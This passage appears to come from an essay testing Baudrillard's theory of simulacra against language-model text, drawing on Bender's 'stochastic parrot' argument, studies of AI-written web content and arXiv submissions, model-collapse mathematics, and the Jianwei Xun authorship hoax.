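Baudrillard's "The Precession of Simulacra" opens with a false citation of its own, an epigraph credited to Ecclesiastes that ends "The simulacrum is true." The biblical book contains no such line. Readers who repeat the attribution spread the invented verse, much as writers who cited Williamson's missing paper spread the reference to it. The joke works only on readers who know, or find out, that the verse is not in Ecclesiastes.

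### Does a model have an original?

One objection to all these readings is that the output of a model trained on human writing does have an original, namely that writing. The output would then belong in the first phase, as a faithful reflection of the writing, or in the second, as a distorted one. Quelhas Freire's digital common and Krayewski's soup both suggest such an original. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) likewise describes a language model as drawing on an immense archive of human writing and reusing its genres and habits of argument.

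A follower of Baudrillard could reply, first, that the archive is not an original because it was already full of advertising, publicity and news about news. That is true of some of it, but it also contained tide tables and repair manuals, and nobody has shown that those had lost their referents. The second reply is that an individual output need not copy any particular thing. Jan Kowalski is not a copy of any single professor, and the footnote with Keyes's name on it refers to a paper that doesn't exist.

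The second reply is right, but it changes what the phases apply to. The false footnote does have an original for its form, namely the thousands of real footnotes that taught the model what one looks like. It lacks a referent for its claim. The true footnotes in the same document have both. So "model-written text" as a whole doesn't belong in any of the four phases, and a reader has to sort it claim by claim, as with human writing. (Models trained on other models' output, which can cause model collapse, are a harder case.)

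### Why the two arguments don't add up

Only some of these writers connect Baudrillard with Bender. Krayewski quotes "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" at length, and Lutostański uses its claim that models have no communicative intent as a main support for his own argument. Quelhas Freire and Barile don't cite Bender at all, and Debrix argues with Han. The link between the two bodies of work is therefore weaker than their similar language suggests.

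Bender and Baudrillard both argue that fluent signs can circulate with nothing behind them. Their arguments also both have roots in Saussure. Bender and her colleagues describe languages as systems of signs that pair form with meaning, which is close to Saussure's pairing of signifier and signified. But Bender thinks people's signs still have meaning, while Baudrillard thinks the system that guaranteed it has collapsed.

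Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and writes a note that says "the bridge is closed", and a chatbot with no information about the bridge produces a note with the same words. For Bender and Koller, the notes differ completely, because the engineer wanted to tell people something about a bridge. Baudrillard's theory, taken literally, contradicts this, because it makes the engineer's note a simulacrum too. If Baudrillard is right, the chatbot's note is no emptier than anyone else's, and "stochastic parrot" is no longer a criticism.

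Bender and Baudrillard also differ about what to do. Someone who accepts Bender's account can ask for a camera on the bridge, a label on the chatbot's note, or a company that takes responsibility for mistakes. Baudrillard would have seen no point in any of these.

Lutostański and Krayewski try to use both Baudrillard's argument and Bender's, but in practice they rely on Bender's and take mostly vocabulary from Baudrillard. Lutostański's contrast between simulated fiction and "human expression" depends on human writers still expressing things, although Baudrillard had announced the end of the classical sign decades earlier.

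One useful part of Baudrillard's theory is his example of the patient who simulates an illness and produces real symptoms. A well-organised paragraph with technical terms and careful qualifications used to be a fairly good symptom of a writer who had done some work. Chatbots produce the symptom without the work, so it is now weaker evidence of that work, even in a text that a person wrote. Cabitza and Colombo describe nearly the same change without drawing on Baudrillard. They accept that generated text has meaning, but argue that it is separated from the sources, checks and responsible people that would justify believing it. This can happen to true sentences as easily as to false ones.

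Unlike Baudrillard, they think that people can repair the damage. They compare a doctor who consults only a chatbot with one whose system shows the relevant passages of a clinical guideline, marks disagreements and requires a signature before anything enters the patient's record. Both doctors may be using the same model, but the second can find out where a claim came from. This seems a better account of the problem than calling the text "meaningless" or "hyperreal", because it explains why the same sentence can be safe to use in one setting and not in another.

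### If signs never needed anything behind them

A third group of writers thinks that Bender and Baudrillard both lament the loss of something that never existed. In *ChatGPT*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) argue that people who dismiss chatbots as fakes and people who see signs of a mind in them share an assumption that goes back to Plato: that a true reality behind appearances settles which side is right. They want to drop this assumption, and quote Friedrich Nietzsche's remark that in abolishing the true world we have also abolished the apparent one. If there is no hidden reality for it to fall short of, a chatbot's output is simply text that people and machines have produced together, rather than an illusion of text.

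They name Bender and answer her objection that models have no access to the things words refer to by citing Saussure's claim that language contains only differences. A dictionary defines words by other words, so a reader who follows the definitions finds only more words. The philosopher Jacques Derrida extended this idea to all writing, and the critic Roland Barthes located a text's meaning in its reader, not its author. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel therefore calls language models "structuralist machines" and treats the parrot criticism as a case of logocentrism, Derrida's name for the belief that words derive their authority from a living speaker in touch with reality.

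Vromen's *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) gives the idea a technical form. An early program called word2vec assigned each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Vromen equates a word's position relative to all the others with Saussure's signified. Later models adjust a word's representation to the sentence around it, so he redefines meaning as a distribution over the contexts in which a sign occurs. New contexts can always change that distribution.

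On this view, as largely on Piantadosi and Hill's, signs ordinarily refer to other signs, so the catastrophe Baudrillard describes did not happen, and what Bender says is missing from model-written text was never needed for meaning. The position deserves more attention than it gets from writers who call such text a simulacrum, because it explains why the text makes sense to its readers, a fact those writers find awkward.

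The argument is circular, though. Vromen says at the start that a suitable theory of meaning should do without reference, because models work inside a closed system of text. He then finds that models have meaning according to the theory he has chosen. The dictionary example has a similar gap, because a dictionary is useful to people who already know some of its words, and most of them learned those words from other people while looking at things such as dogs and spoons. Vromen also sets aside training with human feedback, and leaves knowledge and truth for another occasion.

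Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't deny that things exist outside texts, and they reject the idea that anything goes. They say that people work out standards of truth together and keep renewing them. Citation is one such standard, since scholars agreed that a footnote should name a work that exists. But applying it means looking for Keyes's paper and finding that there isn't one, and the distinction between what a footnote appears to be and what it is works very well for that.

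## The spread of model-written text and the loss of meaning

Anyone can check a footnote by looking for the paper it names. It is much harder to check whether public writing as a whole is losing its meaning, which is what Baudrillard argued in "The Implosion of Meaning in the Media", a later chapter of *Simulacra and Simulation*. He wrote that the world has "more and more information, and less and less meaning", and considered three ways the two trends might be related:

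1. Information produces meaning, but people lose meaning faster than information can replace it.
2. Information has nothing to do with meaning. Baudrillard attributes this view to Claude Shannon, the American mathematician whose theory of communication measures messages without regard to what they mean.
3. Information destroys meaning.

Baudrillard argues for the third position, that information destroys meaning. His main reason is that the media stage communication instead of producing it. Radio phone-ins and appeals to take part tell listeners that they matter, but the exchange stays within a closed circuit. He adds that the constant pressure of information breaks up social life, but he offers no measurements for either claim.

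In a footnote he proposes, as a heresy, that "INFORMATION = ENTROPY". Shannon had in fact used the word "entropy" for his own measure of information since 1948:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible symbol. H is high when the next symbol is hard to guess, so a page of random letters scores higher than a page of English. H therefore doesn't measure whether a text means anything, and Shannon never intended it to.

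Each hypothesis predicts something different about model-written text. If information adds meaning too slowly, readers should still learn from new text, and more of it should help. If information and meaning are unrelated, accuracy and variety should stay level however much text models produce. The destructive hypothesis needs the strongest evidence, because the new text would have to be bad and also take something away from writing that was fine before. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, proposes thresholds and falsification tests for a similar idea, "referential erosion", but analyses no data.

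### How much text models write

In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned that people would publish model-written text and developers would train later models on it, spreading its stereotypes to both readers and new models. The best-known forecast is the literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum's essay "Prepare for the Textpocalypse", published in The Atlantic in March 2023. In the media scholar Davin Heckman's summary, models take over "workaday writing", then train on one another's output until machine text overwhelms human writing. Heckman himself expects something like hyperinflation, with people leaving libraries with wheelbarrows full of worthless words.

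*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of model-written text on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026, and ran them through detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of models' prose.

Detectors of model-written text make many mistakes on real web pages. The main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when hardly any model-written text was online. On test sets, it caught about 72% of fully machine-written English texts and only 36% of those in other languages. Visokay and colleagues used such error rates to correct the raw counts. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had been growing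 by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. One difference is that Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages flagged, without correcting for the ones the detector misses. But correcting 10% with the detection rate above would only raise it to about 14%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the detector threshold and in which pages, and which parts of them, the two teams scored. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of three, neither can be treated as accurate to a decimal place.

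Both figures cover all pages online, including old ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' count, also gets 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, puts the AI share of new articles higher, at about half, and thinks it has levelled off. Even if it has, the share among all pages will keep rising as new pages are added.

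The figures for news are lower. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use, mostly at small local papers, in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% of Reddit posts up to July 2024 and over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

People read some web pages more than others, though. Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. On the roughly 900 most-linked sites, the figure was 11.6%. Those sites hold about 4% of the pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. So the share of model-written text that people meet on web pages is probably lower than the headline figure. But a crawl of web pages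 leaves out the summaries that search engines generate on the spot, and in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read those. None of these studies measures how much of what people read comes from a model.

### Does the new text add anything?

If Baudrillard's first hypothesis is right, model-written pages should add some meaning, but not enough to make up for what is lost. Dolezal and colleagues tested this indirectly. They used a program to represent the content of each page as a list of numbers, then measured how close these lists were for pairs of pages. Pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar than pairs of human-written ones. Average similarity across all sites was also higher in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47).

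A new model-written page probably adds less than a new human one. The 33% difference is small in absolute terms, because the scores were 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means the same content. A rise in average similarity also doesn't mean that any idea has disappeared. Repeating one idea many times leaves the others in place, although it makes them harder to find. The real loss would come if people stopped writing about those other ideas, and this study can't show whether they have.

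Research is the clearest case of good work getting harder to find. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteers check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators also saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October 1, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

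These counts don't show how many of the papers a model wrote. Boboris says AI tools are helping drive the increase by speeding up parts of research, which arXiv allows. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so a careful author can lose a month's allowance to a moderator's mistake.

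Avasthi begins her post by disclosing that she "ranted to Claude", had it organise her complaints, then argued with it and revised the draft. A detector might well flag the result, and "AI-edited" pages count towards the 24%. But she had something to say, and readers can tell what it was. The same may be true of much of what these studies call AI text, so their percentages don't measure how much writing is meaningless.

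Baudrillard thought that people who believed the first hypothesis would hope that free speech and pirate radio could make up for the failing media by adding more voices. Avasthi's plea to let more papers in is similar. The arXiv figures support her to the extent that some of the extra papers are good, but they also suggest a shortage of people to check papers, which more papers won't fix.

### Does the amount of text matter at all?

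The second hypothesis predicts that meaning will change little as model-written text accumulates, and several of Dolezal and colleagues' results seem consistent with this. They compared monthly samples of websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant association between the amount of AI text and factual errors, links to outside sources, wordiness or uniformity of style. In their survey of US adults, however, 75% believed that AI was making false information more common online, and 83% believed that individual styles were disappearing.

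The public may be wrong, but these tests can't show it. The study had only 33 monthly samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The error test is even weaker. Fact-checkers looked up claims from each site, and the error rate counted only those that reliable evidence contradicted. Chatbots make it easy to invent a customer's story or an expert nobody can trace, but the checkers would mark such claims "not enough evidence", and they wouldn't count as errors.

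The style test compared sites by their three-letter sequences, which is a crude way to detect a shared style. Bestvater and colleagues looked for particular habits instead, and found that between 2023 and 2026 the use of em dashes on recent pages roughly doubled. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though such sentences are still rare.

The test for wordiness measured how much a computer could compress each page. This is close to Shannon's idea of information, and neither measures meaning, since random letters are hard to compress but mean nothing. An unchanged score is compatible with all three hypotheses.

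The study found that AI-generated and AI-assisted sites scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as human-written ones. This is one of its clearest findings, and it fits the second hypothesis poorly. If a hotel's website, a review of the hotel and a local news story about it are all equally positive, their praise is a weaker sign that the hotel is good, even though the words still mean what they did.

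### Can new text damage other writing?

Baudrillard's preferred hypothesis would gain support if model-written text made human writing worth less. A case from October 2026 comes close to showing this. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI. If the denial is true, the spread of model-written text has harmed a writer who did not use AI.

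Dolezal and colleagues worry that this could extend to readers discounting everything they see online, but they didn't measure it. If it happened, readers would lose trust rather than meaning, because someone who suspects that a model wrote a story can still follow the plot.

### Model collapse

Model collapse, a problem in engineering, is the strongest candidate for information that destroys information. Models lose variety and accuracy when developers train them repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

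A small calculation shows how it works. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new bell curve to them. Draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another, and keep going. Each fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance, which measures the spread, shrinks by 1% a round:

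E[σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/100)ᵗ σ²₀

After 100 rounds, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original variance is left. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that stay wide raise the average. Rare items disappear first. If a phrase appears once in a thousand sentences, a batch of 100 sentences has about a 90% chance of not containing it, and a model trained only on that batch cannot learn it.

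Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that correcting the 1% bias doesn't help. The variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, with probability one, because random errors build up and nothing pulls the curve back. They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They scored each generation by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34, and later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, the models got only slightly worse. (These runs also trained for longer, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

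Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year. As *Technohybridism* (2026) reports, they found that collapse can be avoided if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the bell curve example, suppose that every batch stays in the pile, including the original 100 numbers, and each new curve is fitted to the whole pile. The expected loss in round k is then only 1/(100k²), because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The losses add up to less than 2% however long the process runs, even though only 1% of the pile is real after 100 rounds.

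The web mostly accumulates text, since new pages rarely delete old ones and developers can keep archives from before 2022. But old pages contain nothing about new events, so a model learning about this year will depend more on recent text, much of it model-written. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) says that researchers are still working out when collapse would appear in large-scale training. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody knows whether it happens when models learn from a mix of different companies' models rather than only from their own predecessors. Models did improve greatly while the share of model-written pages rose from almost nothing to about a quarter.

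*Technohybridism* also points out that text circulates among people without a model being retrained. An employee might paste a chatbot's phrase into a report, and a colleague might repeat it in a speech. At each step somebody can decide not to pass it on, a choice the bell-curve calculation doesn't include. People could still choose the same few phrases over and over, but the mathematics of collapse doesn't show that they will.

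### Does collapse support Baudrillard?

*Simulation Without Ground*, a paper on the ethics of generative AI, interprets model collapse through media theory. It introduces the term "Simulacral Drift" for a process in which training on synthetic output "displaces empirical reference", which makes both the models and their users' thinking worse. The paper collects no data of its own and bases its claim about users on a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which found weaker recall and less brain activity in people who used a language model. That study isn't evidence about training models on their own output, though it may be a good reason to worry about using chatbots.

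A deeper problem with the comparison to Baudrillard is that collapse can only be measured as distance from an original, while he thought that simulation had put an end to originals and that nothing could bring them back. The 37% in the calculation is a share of the first curve's variance, and Shumailov and colleagues detected the damage by testing each generation on real Wikipedia articles. Visokay and colleagues likewise needed pages from before 2022 to find out how often their detectors were wrong. In Baudrillard's terms, a collapsed model is a bad copy, which belongs to his second phase, and keeping some of the original data prevents most of the damage.

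Model collapse isn't evidence about reference either way, because it is a distance between one set of signs and another. A defender of Baudrillard could rightly point out that the original Wikipedia articles are signs too. A model could lose nearly all its variety and end up repeating a single true sentence about a real bridge. It would be useless as a model, but the sentence would still be about the bridge.

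Baudrillard's theory would fit better if all the originals disappeared. Without any text from before 2022 for comparison, later readers might not notice how narrow writing had become, which is a good reason to keep archives.

### The philosopher who didn't exist

In early 2025, *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*), a book attributed to a philosopher named Jianwei Xun, attracted attention in Europe. It argues that Donald Trump and Elon Musk hold power by multiplying stories so fast that it is futile to try to verify any one of them. Cooley (2025) notes in *Authored Intelligence* that this argument extends a thesis familiar to readers of *Simulacra and Simulation*. In April, the Italian magazine L'Espresso revealed that Xun did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, the Italian philosopher and publisher credited as the book's translator, had produced it with the help of AI models.

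The affair seems to support Baudrillard. Critics and journalists had discussed the ideas of an author who didn't exist, and the book attributed to him was about how easily people are deceived in this way. They had imagined a person behind the text, much as Bender says readers do with any fluent text. Cooley concludes instead that people are more disturbed by the idea of AI taking over authorship than by media manipulation that stops them telling what is real.

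But the exposure itself is hard to fit into Baudrillard's theory. The question of whether Xun existed had an answer, a magazine found it, and readers who had admired the book cared what it was. The book is also a poor example of signs with no one behind them, because Colamedici had something to say about manufactured reality and chose an elaborate way to say it.

The Xun affair can't be evidence for Baudrillard's theory, because the theory fits either outcome. As with Disneyland, Baudrillard could say that exposing one fake philosopher reassures readers that other authors are real, which may be true. But if Xun had never been exposed, his success would also have counted as confirmation.
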